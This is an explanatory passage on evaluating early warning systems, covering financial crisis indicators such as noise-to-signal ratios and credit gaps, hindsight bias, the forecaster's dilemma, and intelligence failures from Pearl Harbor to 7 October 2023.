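The method sorts months, not crises, into the two-by-two table. For each indicator, the researchers choose the percentile that gives the smallest noise-to-signal ratio (the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate). A ratio of 0.25 means a signal is four times as likely before a crisis as in quiet times, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 or more is useless.

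In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) recalculated the ratios for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The last column of this selection gives the chance of a crisis after a signal minus the average chance.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio | Change in the chance of a crisis, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, compared with its trend | 0.25 | +29 |
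| Growth of money supply relative to reserves | 0.39 | +17 |
| Growth of reserves | 0.44 | +15 |
| Export growth | 0.60 | +9 |
| Growth of domestic credit relative to GDP | 0.78 | +4 |
| Growth of industrial production | 1.14 | −2 |
| Growth of share prices | 1.59 | −6 |

Kaminsky and colleagues found 12 useful indicators, but Berg and Pattillo found only eight, even when they used the same 20 countries over the same years. They could not match 14 of the 76 original crisis dates when they applied the same definition of a crisis, and they found that small revisions to the IMF's statistics could strongly affect the results.

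Kaminsky later combined the indicators into a single score. Each signaling indicator adds the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, so the real exchange rate adds 4 and exports add 1.7. The probability of a crisis at a given score is the share of past months with that score that were followed by a crisis.

Choosing thresholds by the smallest noise-to-signal ratio favors indicators that rarely signal. An indicator that signals in 5% of the months before crises and 0.5% of quiet months has a ratio of 0.1. One that signals in 60% of the months before crises and 12% of quiet months has a ratio of 0.2, which looks worse, though it gives twelve times as many correct signals.

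### What the models would have shown before the Asian crisis

Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, and the crisis spread to Malaysia, Indonesia and Korea. Berg and Pattillo asked how well the existing models would have helped an analyst in late 1996 predict the crisis. They took three models that economists had designed before 1997 and re-estimated them without later data. They could not use even the data from 1995 and 1996 to set thresholds for the signals approach, because an analyst in April 1997 could not yet know whether a crisis would follow a signal from May 1995 within 24 months.

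The test applies these thresholds to the 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996, which gives 460 country-months. A country-month counts as an alarm if the estimated probability of a crisis is above 25%.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 hits | 52 false alarms | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 misses | 286 correct negatives | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

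The model raised an alarm in 25% of the months before crises. It was right in 69% of all months, while a forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right in 73%. As with Finley's tornadoes, that comparison is too harsh, because the alarms carried some information. A crisis followed 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of the months without one. With a cutoff of 50%, the model gave only six alarms, five of them correct, and missed 117 of the months before crises.

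Berg and Pattillo report a p-value of 0.014 for the hypothesis that the alarms were uninformative. The standard test that produces this value treats all 460 months as independent, but the 122 pre-crisis months could have come from as few as seven countries. If the data held a third as much independent information, the p-value would be about 0.15. The evidence that the model could time crises is therefore weak.

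The model did better at ranking countries. Its average probabilities for 1996 had a correlation of 0.54 with how severely each country suffered in 1997, and they explained 28% of the variation in the ranking. But it ranked the Philippines and Brazil highest, and neither had a crisis in 1997 by its definition. It ranked Thailand, which suffered most, 16th of 23, and Indonesia 18th.

Under the cost-loss rule, these alarms could have changed little. The chance of a crisis was 24% without an alarm and 37% with one, so an alarm would affect the decision only for someone whose precautions cost between 24% and 37% of the loss they would prevent. Someone with cheaper precautions should take them even without an alarm, and someone with more expensive ones should not take them even with one.

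The other two models were no better than guesswork. Frankel and Rose's model used yearly data on developing countries. No country in the test had a crisis in 1997 by its definition, because the Asian currencies fell too late in the year. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model had explained 69% of the differences in how hard the Mexican crisis hit 20 countries in 1995. It explained 44% with revised data and three more countries, and its best forecast for 1997 explained 5%.

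In 1998 Tornell published a modified version of this model. When he fitted it only to the 1994–95 crisis, it predicted the pattern of the 1997 crisis well. But he had chosen the modifications after seeing 1997, and leaving data out of the fit does not make a test out-of-sample if the designer already knows what happened. Berg and Pattillo note that two other economists then tried his model on the crises of 1998, where it performed poorly.

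They also gave the signals model two variables that economists considered important before 1997: the current account balance and the level of the money supply relative to reserves. The hit rate rose to 32% and the false alarm ratio fell to 60%. They answer the question in their title "yes, but not very well". Edison separately tested an extended signals model in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses.

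Human analysts also did poorly. The credit rating agency Moody's changed its view of Thailand to "negative" in February 1997, and did not downgrade the other crisis countries until the middle of the year or later.

### Tracking forecasts as they come

An evaluator can remove hindsight altogether by recording forecasts when the models produce them and waiting to see whether crises follow. IMF staff have done this for several currency crisis models since 1999. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2004), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, report mixed results from the first years. One long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another was unclear. Two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

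This is probably the best kind of evidence on whether such models work, since nobody could adjust a model, a threshold or a figure once the outcome was known. But a few years bring few crises, so the unclear result for one model is unsurprising, and the good result for the other could partly be luck.

Google Flu Trends shows why a single successful test isn't enough. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official US figures on visits to doctors for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that fitted best. Their estimates almost perfectly matched the 2007–08 figures, which they had held back for testing. But that was an ordinary flu season, like those they had used to choose the terms. In 2009 the system underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that, after a revision, it had overestimated flu in 100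 of 108 weeks from August 2011. They also found that a simple projection from the official figures would have been more accurate, even though those figures were two weeks old. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Which countries the 2008 crisis hit

The 2008 financial crisis let economists test older theories on new outcomes. Rose and Spiegel measured the crisis in 107 countries by combining the 2008 changes in GDP, share prices, credit ratings and the exchange rate. They tested sixty-odd possible causes, using data from 2006 or earlier, and found that most failed to explain which countries suffered. They concluded that early warning systems deserve skepticism, since these must also predict when a crisis will come.

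Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reviewed more than eighty papers and found that central bank reserves and past movements in the real exchange rate had been the most frequently successful indicators in past crises. They then compared these two indicators with six measures of damage in 2008–09, which were falls in GDP, falls in industrial production, currency depreciation, stock market performance, losses of reserves and whether the country joined an IMF program. Countries with larger reserves in 2007 suffered consistently less. A recent rise in the real exchange rate predicted devaluation and pressure on the currency.

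Frankel and Saravelos think the choice of dates probably explains why their results are stronger than those of Rose and Spiegel. They measured the damage from late 2008 to early 2009, while Rose and Spiegel used figures for the whole of 2008. The crisis became much worse in September 2008, so figures for the full year mix months of calm with the worst of the panic. This explanation is plausible, though Frankel and Saravelos chose their dates after the event.

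Frankel and Saravelos have the better case on the choice of indicators. The real exchange rate and reserves had already stood out in past crises, so a good fit for these two is less likely to be luck than one found by searching through sixty variables. Both also did well in the 1970–95 figures above. A negative result for most of the sixty causes is compatible with a positive result for these two.

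However, both studies took the date of the global shock as given and examined which countries it hurt most, so neither tested an alarm. A statistically significant link between low reserves and damage does not show how many countries with low reserves came through unharmed, and an official would need that figure to decide whether to act.

### The credit gap and the debt service ratio

Economists now rely mostly on measures of debt to warn of banking crises. The theory, which goes back to Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, is that in good times lending and asset prices push each other up until borrowers can no longer repay. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, regularly publishes two indicators based on this idea.

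The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between the debt of households and companies, as a percentage of GDP, and the long-run trend of that percentage. If they owe 160% of GDP and the trend is 148%, the gap is 12 percentage points. The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which takes a series y and finds the trend g that minimizes

Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ₊₁ − gₜ) − (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes direction, so a larger λ gives a smoother trend. Economists who study ordinary business cycles in quarterly data set λ at 1,600. The BIS uses 400,000 because it assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long, and the usual rule multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio (1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600). The BIS recalculates the trend each quarter using only the data up to that quarter, because officials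 would have had no later data at the time.

The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. Analysts subtract each country's average over the previous 15 or 20 years, because normal levels differ between countries. Most countries don't collect data on repayments, so the BIS estimates them from interest rates, the length of loans and the amount of debt. Unlike the credit gap, the ratio rises when interest rates rise, even if nobody borrows more.

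Under international banking rules, regulators also use the credit gap as a guide when setting the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital they make banks hold during a boom. The suggested buffer reaches its maximum once the gap exceeds 10 points.

### Timing and stability

Banks get a year to comply with a higher capital buffer, so a perfect warning one month before a crisis would come too late. In a draft titled *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) therefore judged early warning indicators (EWIs) on timing and stability as well as accuracy. They wanted a signal at least one year before a crisis but no more than five, because a regulator who curbs a boom very early loses political support. They also wanted the signal to persist as the crisis approached, because officials usually watch a trend for some time before acting, and a signal that keeps switching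 on and off gives them a reason to wait.

Four indicators were tested on 27 economies with 25 crises. All four looked good when a signal counted as correct if a crisis came within the next five years. The area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for the credit gap, 0.91 for the debt service ratio, 0.80 for property prices relative to their trend, and 0.75 for GDP growth.

They then calculated the area separately for each quarter before a crisis. GDP growth had no significant predictive power except in the last two quarters, when it was unusually low. Its area of 0.75 was mostly an artifact of the five-year window. The credit gap's area stayed near 0.80 throughout the five years, while the debt service ratio's reached almost 0.90 just before a crisis and was lower at longer horizons. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), likewise finds the credit gap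 best at long horizons and the debt service ratio best at short ones.

Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann repeated the exercise with more countries and newer data in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018). The table shows the area under the ROC curve at four points before a crisis.

| Indicator | 12 quarters before | 8 quarters | 4 quarters | 1 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
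| Debt service ratio | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Household debt service ratio | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Property price gap | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Property prices fail the stability test because they often start falling before banks do, so the signal disappears when the risk is highest, even though it is useful two years ahead. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore check whether property prices were far above trend at any time in the previous three years. Combining that condition with the debt measures cut the noise-to-signal ratio of the debt service ratio from 22% to 12%, while still catching about two-thirds of crises.

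### How good is a low noise-to-signal ratio?

To avoid indicators that hardly ever signal, Aldasoro and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two-thirds of crises. For the credit gap, that threshold is 9 points, which caught 80% of 30 crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 26%.

The BIS ratio of false alarms to hits is not comparable with the ratios for currency crises. Kaminsky and colleagues counted months in both halves of the ratio. The BIS method counts quarters for the false alarms but crises for the hits, and a crisis counts as predicted if the gap was above the threshold in any of the 12 quarters before it. An indicator therefore has 12 chances to score a hit for each crisis, which raises the hit rate even if the indicator is useless.

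An indicator that is unrelated to crises and in alarm for three years out of every fifteen has a false alarm rate of 20%. But a three-year window placed at random overlaps an alarm 38% of the time, because the alarm can begin before the window or end after it. The indicator's noise-to-signal ratio is therefore 0.20 / 0.38, or 52%. The credit gap's 26% is clearly better, but it is about half the ratio expected by chance, not a quarter of it.

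The method also penalizes very early warnings. The credit gap tends to cross its threshold long before a crisis, sometimes by five to seven years, and all those early quarters count as false alarms. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that about half of all breaches lead to a crisis within three years. They also warn that crises are rare and their results uncertain. Of the 19 crises for which they had all the indicators, 12 belonged to the global crisis of 2007–08, so the sample provides fewer than 19 independent tests.

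Their paper also provides a small prospective test. In June 2017 both the credit gap and the debt service ratio were above their thresholds in Canada, China and Hong Kong. Canada and Hong Kong had no systemic banking crisis in the following three years, so their signals count as false alarms under the BIS's rule, though action by the authorities may have helped to prevent a crisis.

### The credit gap before the 2007–08 crisis

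Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2021), in *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*, ran a test for 2007–08 much like Berg and Pattillo's for 1997. They took 21 advanced economies, 14 of which had a banking crisis in those years. They calculated the trend in five ways and used data up to 2004 to choose the smoothness of each trend and the alarm threshold. For comparison, they included the standard BIS gap with its threshold of 9.

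| How the trend is calculated | Threshold | Crisis countries flagged (of 14) | Other countries flagged (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BIS gap | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter, retuned | 9.4 | 8 | 5 |
| Bayesian time series model | 7.3 | 7 | 5 |
| Hamilton filter, a regression method | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Growth of the credit ratio | 12.8 | 7 | 4 |
| Moving average | 1.7 | 13 | 6 |

Beltran and colleagues seem too generous in judging that most of these indicators performed reasonably well because they caught most of the countries that had a crisis. The standard gap flagged 57% of the countries that had a crisis and 71% of those that did not, a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.25. The moving average caught 13 of 14 crises only by flagging 19 of the 21 countries. With so few countries, the differences could easily be due to chance, but the table contains almost no evidence that credit gaps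 could be used to identify which rich countries were in danger.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the gap altogether. First, 13 of the 21 countries were above the BIS threshold before the crisis, so an official looking at rich countries as a whole would have had grounds for alarm. Second, some countries' crises came from abroad. Switzerland's gap was −4.9, and Aldasoro and colleagues exclude the Swiss crisis from their tests for that reason.

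Using a threshold also discarded useful information about the size of the gap. All six countries with gaps above 20 points (Ireland, Spain, Denmark, Portugal, Greece and Sweden) had a crisis, and none of the other seven countries had a gap above 17.3. A threshold of 20 would have given six hits and no false alarms, but nobody had a reason to choose it in 2004. Anyone who adopted it now would have to wait for new crises to test it.

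The results were worse for emerging economies, where the standard gap caught fewer than half of the crises even in sample, on the data that researchers use to tune such indicators. Beltran and colleagues suggest that less developed financial markets, foreign-currency debt or politics may matter more in those countries.

### Revised data and moving trends

Most tests use today's databases, whose figures may differ from those officials saw at the time because statistics agencies revise their estimates of credit and GDP. The trend used to calculate credit gaps also moves when new quarters are added, even if the old figures stay the same. Drehmann and Juselius cite evidence that revisions to the US data matter little for credit gaps. The moving trend is a bigger problem. In earlier US research described by Beltran and colleagues, gaps calculated in real time signaled excessive credit at the end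 of 2001 and again in the spring of 2003, but both signals disappeared once later data had changed the trend.

They measure this problem with a score for robustness:

R = 1 − Σ |full-sample gap − real-time gap| / (2 Σ |full-sample gap|).

R is 1 if later data never change a gap. Growth rates and moving averages always have an R of 1 because they depend only on past values. Beltran and colleagues then chose the smoothness and threshold again, giving equal weight to robustness and avoiding errors. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate in 2007–08 fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Always warning or never warning would each score 0.50, so the retuned indicator is only slightly better than having none.

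The long trend could also delay the alarm after a large boom and bust. Spain's credit gap was −50.7 points in June 2017, and Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, reports that it was still −26.8 in 2025. Funcas interprets this as a sign of how much borrowers have reduced their debts, but the boom before 2008 probably also contributed by raising the trend. Spanish credit would have to rise by almost 36 points of GDP relative to its trend to set off the alarm, so a dangerous new boom could grow large without a signal. The gaps of the United States, South Korea and China were also negative in 2025.

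### More complex models and newer tests

*An Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Systemic Banking Crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) compared machine learning with conventional models on crises outside the data used to fit them. It concluded that conventional models could have predicted many of the crises, while the machine learning models needed improvement before anyone could rely on them. The most important indicators were strong growth in credit and investment, rising asset prices and external imbalances. Machine learning models are more flexible, so they can find many patterns in a few dozen crises, most of which won't recur.

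One way to get more events is to predict the failures of individual banks, as *Failing Banks* (2025) does with US records going back to 1863. For each year, it estimates every bank's chance of failure from the bank's own finances, using only data from earlier years, and averages these chances to forecast the national failure rate. The forecasts track the actual rate closely, including the spikes during banking crises. This is some of the strongest evidence that financial disasters are predictable from past data. The paper calls the test "pseudo-out-of-sample" because the researchers designed the model knowing the history. Turning the forecasts into an alarm would also require a threshold and a count of false alarms.

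*ASRI* (2026) presents an index of risk across cryptocurrency markets and tests it on four crises, setting the threshold for each using only earlier data. The index crossed the threshold before all four, on average about 26 days ahead. But it raised so many alarms before the two earliest crises (the collapse of the Terra and Luna coins, and that of the lender Celsius and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital) that the paper does not claim a working early warning system. It claims only that the result did not come from setting the threshold with hindsight. Even without the false alarms, four hits out of four would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 40%.

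## What goes wrong when only the surprises are examined

Economists had credit gap figures for the rich countries that escaped the 2007–08 crisis as well as those it hit, so they could tell that the gap was a poor guide to which countries would be hit. Governments usually make no such comparison after a surprise attack or an unforeseen disaster. They appoint an inquiry, whose members read what officials had on file before that one event and ask why nobody acted on it.

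### What an inquiry looks at

In the invented country of 50 districts, the warning system missed two disasters in 20 years. Those two would get inquiries, but the eight hits probably would not, and nobody would review the 40 false alarms or the 950 quiet district-years. The investigators would therefore examine only two of the 1,000 district-years, both chosen because the system had failed.

An inquiry that examines only the surprises will almost certainly find signs of trouble, even if the signs are worthless. Suppose officials receive ten kinds of report, such as rumors, troop movements and odd purchases, and each kind turns up independently in 30% of district-years, whether or not a disaster follows. On average, three of the ten will be on file before a disaster, and the chance of having none is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The inquiry can then list three signs that officials ignored. If it recommended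 an alarm whenever at least three signs were present, each district would be on alert in 62% of all years, whether or not a disaster followed.

Investigators cannot tell whether a sign helped predict a disaster unless they know how often it appeared when no disaster followed, and the files on a missed disaster do not contain that information.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The best-known study of a surprise attack is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Wohlstetter used "signal" for a clue that points to a particular danger and "noise" for clues that are irrelevant or point elsewhere. American officials had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, but in her account they could not pick them out from the noise.

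*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) sets out the main signals that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, wrote that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy issued a war warning, but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. Three days later the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs, and the carriers sailing toward Hawaii kept radio silence. Edward Layton, the US fleet's intelligence officer, assumed the carriers were still in Japanese home waters. Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching, and the officer on duty took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland.

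Several of these signals had appeared before without an attack on Hawaii, so they pointed to Pearl Harbor less clearly than the list suggests. Admiral Kimmel, the fleet's commander, later told Congress that his staff had repeatedly lost track of Japan's carriers during the previous six months, for more than a week at a time. Wohlstetter also describes a full alert in Hawaii in June 1940 against a raid from across the Pacific that never came. An alarm triggered whenever the carriers went silent would have been false several times in 1941 before it was right. Given what the fleet stood to lose, such an alarm might still have been justified under the cost-loss rule, but judging this requires counting the earlier times the carriers went silent.

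Copple concludes that military planners should stop waiting for unambiguous warning and act on ambiguous evidence. This would lower the threshold for acting and produce more false alarms. Copple's two detailed cases (the other is the 1973 war) are both surprises, so they illustrate the harm a high threshold can do but provide no evidence about the harm a low one would do.

### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

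The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, so analysts hedge their judgments, and reforms adopted after a disaster weaken as the memory fades. The remedies can cause problems of their own. An agency that always reports the worst case, for example, wastes money on threats that don't materialize and teaches its readers to discount its reports. Betts thought that better procedures could help only at the margin, and he ended by recommending "tolerance for disaster".

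A year later, Steve Chan warned in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* against labeling episodes as failures after the fact. If researchers choose cases by their bad outcome and then find rigid assumptions in them, they can't tell whether the assumptions caused the failure, because analysts may have been just as rigid when they were right. For example, Davis recounts that before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US analysts had repeatedly judged an Iraqi attack unlikely in the near term because they assumed Iraq needed years to recover from its war with Iran. Doug MacEachin, who later ran the CIA's analysis branch, criticized them for rarely examining this assumption. He was right, but the assumption had produced correct forecasts until that summer.

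Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, finds no agreed definition of "intelligence failure" in the many case studies. In 1962 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba, but it also advised continued surveillance, which then found the missiles. One could score this as a miss because of the estimate or as a hit because of the advice.

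Critics reply that some failures were avoidable. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School accepts, in an essay for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, that scholars have studied failures while neglecting successes. But he points out that accurate information and even formal warnings usually exist before a surprise, and he thinks governments can learn to act on them. The existence of this information is weaker evidence than it looks, since the ten worthless signs would also be on file before almost every surprise. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) offers better evidence because it compares failures with successes, such as Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Dahl found that success required precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen.

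Betts and his critics can both be right. A system with a hit rate of 80% will miss two disasters in ten over the long run, but somebody might still have caught those particular two. To show that a failure was avoidable, a critic has to name a rule that officials could have adopted beforehand and that would have caught the attack without raising more false alarms than they could tolerate. At Pearl Harbor, the radar contact comes closest to passing this test. Copple notes that the duty officer did not radio the approaching aircraft to identify them. A call would have taken almost no effort, so it was worth making even if the chance of an attack was tiny, but it would have gained the defenders less than an hour.

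### Judging with the outcome in mind

Investigators also know the outcome, and this changes how likely it seems. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect with students in Israel. In the main experiment of *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of these groups were told a false outcome.

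| Outcome of the war | Probability given by people told no outcome | Probability given by people told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across all versions of the experiment there were 24 such comparisons, and people rated the reported outcome as more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Their beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, this fact scored 5.8 among people who believed the British had won, 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 among those who did not know the outcome.

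Some of this could be sensible, because an outcome is evidence about how such wars tend to go. But people did not notice the change. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the error was 8.7 points. Investigators trying to work out what an official should have seen face much the same task.

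The shift is large enough to make a sound decision look like a blunder. Fischhoff calculates that learning the outcome roughly doubled its odds. Suppose an official rightly thought an attack had a 20% chance, and precautions were worthwhile only above 25%, so doing nothing was correct. If hindsight doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, the chance seems to have been 33%, and doing nothing looks negligent.

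People misremember their own forecasts too. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to give probabilities for 15 possible results of each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later unexpectedly asked them to recall those numbers. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events that hadn't happened, the bias was weak and not statistically significant. Officials' recollections are poor evidence of what they expected, so an inquiry should rely on what they wrote at the time.

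Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In a more recent experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight, which is close to Fischhoff's original gap. But when people who had first answered in hindsight were then asked to answer in foresight, their average fell from 59% to 49%. The bias is probably real, but people may be better at setting it aside than Fischhoff's second experiment suggested.

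### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasters who know their work will be checked only after a disaster have a reason to predict disaster all the time. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). The quantity being forecast, which can be thought of as the severity of a season, is the sum of a predictable part with a variance of one third and an unpredictable part with a variance of two thirds. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. The second forecaster always states the long-run average, which is zero. The third, whom they call the extremist, also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error (lower is better).

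| Forecaster | All 10,000 cases | Only the most extreme 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Extreme outcomes occur mostly when the unpredictable part happens to be large, so even an ideal forecast falls short of them. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecaster predicts 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist predicts 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

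Sorting the cases by forecast instead of by outcome shows that the extremist's forecasts are too high. When the ideal forecaster predicts 1, the extremist predicts 3.5, and the outcomes average 1. Evaluators can check a warning system the same way by collecting every occasion when it raised an alarm, or when a certain sign appeared, and seeing what followed.

Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters scored worse than a simpler one in the quarters of weakest growth. In the quarters of highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, even though the current quarter should be easier to forecast.

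*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters judged only after disasters can exaggerate without penalty while no disaster occurs, because nobody is checking, and receive great credit if one does. Holding back a warning can be dangerous for the forecaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's highest court cleared the scientists in 2015.

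The dilemma has recently complicated comparisons between AI and physics-based weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with the European weather center's main physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally did better when scored only on the records that occurred. But it forecast heat records about 1.5 times as often as they happened. It missed 47% of them, and 65% of its heat record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, the AI model most sparing with alarms, missed 73% of the heat records, but only 29% of its heat record forecasts were false alarms.

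With a score that also counted false alarms, the AI models did much better than the physics-based one at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted extremes. Which model is better therefore depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm each are for the user.

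### The attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack, known as Jericho Wall. Copple writes that officials in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had dismissed it as "aspirational" 14 months earlier. According to press reports collected by Gomez, military leaders were told months before the attack that Hamas's training pointed to a large assault, and they described this assessment as "fantasies". According to these reports, the army had judged the risk of an invasion negligible in 2021 and steered intelligence work toward rockets. It trusted the border barrier, and political leaders had units moved from the Gaza border to the West Bank.

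The Israeli army's own investigations, published in February 2025, blamed a long-held belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that any attack would come with advance warning. In March 2025 the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, concluded that it could have prevented the massacre if it had acted differently in the preceding years and on the night itself. In November 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged several of the army's investigations inadequate. Two years after the attack, the government had not set up a state commission of inquiry like the one that followed the 1973 war.

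These investigations concentrate on what officials believed and did before one attack. To score the warnings, an evaluator would also need to know how many other attack plans Israel had obtained from Hamas, Hezbollah and others that were never carried out. Hamas trained for raids for years, so it matters how often similar exercises led to nothing. The night before the attack, the Shin Bet noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza, and an evaluator would want to know how many other nights this had happened. The evaluator would also need the same analysts' warnings about other dangers and what came of them.

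Without these figures, nobody can say whether the signs made an attack likely. An Israeli military official told reporters in 2025 that Hamas had apparently come close to attacking three times before and had put it off. Under the usual scoring, a warning on any of those dates would have counted as a false alarm, and the analysts' next warning might have carried less weight.

The missing data do not excuse the army, however, because it could have prepared for an attack without thinking one likely. If Israel had obtained 50 such plans in 20 years and Hamas had carried out one, each plan would have had a 2% chance of becoming an attack. For a loss on this scale, 2% is probably enough to justify keeping more troops on the border. The criticism that the army didn't prepare for a small risk is stronger than the claim that the intelligence was clear, and it depends much less on hindsight.

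### Scoring every forecast

Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring all the cases, including the uneventful ones. Intelligence agencies have seldom done so. Davis remarked that nobody keeps a scorecard of the CIA's successful warnings, and he concluded that analysts must learn mostly from failures. The remark was his personal view, but it appeared in a paper from the agency's own center for the study of analysis.

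Canada provides the best-known exception. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one strategic assessment unit had made over about six years. They compared the forecast probabilities with what happened. The forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). In one example Mandel gave in the magazine Policy Options, analysts thought it "very unlikely", which the unit recorded as a probability of 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months.

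The analysts did very well, giving high probabilities to most of the things that happened and low ones to most that did not. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened even more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

If a unit judges 100 events "very unlikely", meaning a 1 in 10 chance, about ten of them should happen. An inquiry into one of the ten would find that analysts had told the government war was very unlikely, and it would probably call that a failure. Someone who examined all 100 forecasts would see that the analysts had the odds right.

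The study covers a single unit, and Barnes had worked in the organization he was evaluating. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that these analysts were not comparable with the experts in earlier research, who had forecast much less accurately. Analysts can also score well by choosing easy questions. A larger follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), found no sign that easy topics explained the results. For instance, the analysts were no less skillful in their reports' key judgments.

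In the follow-up, the researchers could turn the wording of only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts into a numerical probability. The other 44% were too vague to score, and vague forecasts are also the easiest to defend after a surprise. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes a way to score them, in which other analysts read each vague forecast and state the probability they think it expresses. It would be simpler if the original analysts wrote down a numerical probability.

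A long record also helps to separate skill from luck. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) reports on a forecasting tournament that collected more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people on 199 events over two years. The people who forecast well tended to keep doing so. Predicting one crash, even if it makes an economist famous, isn't enough to establish this consistency.

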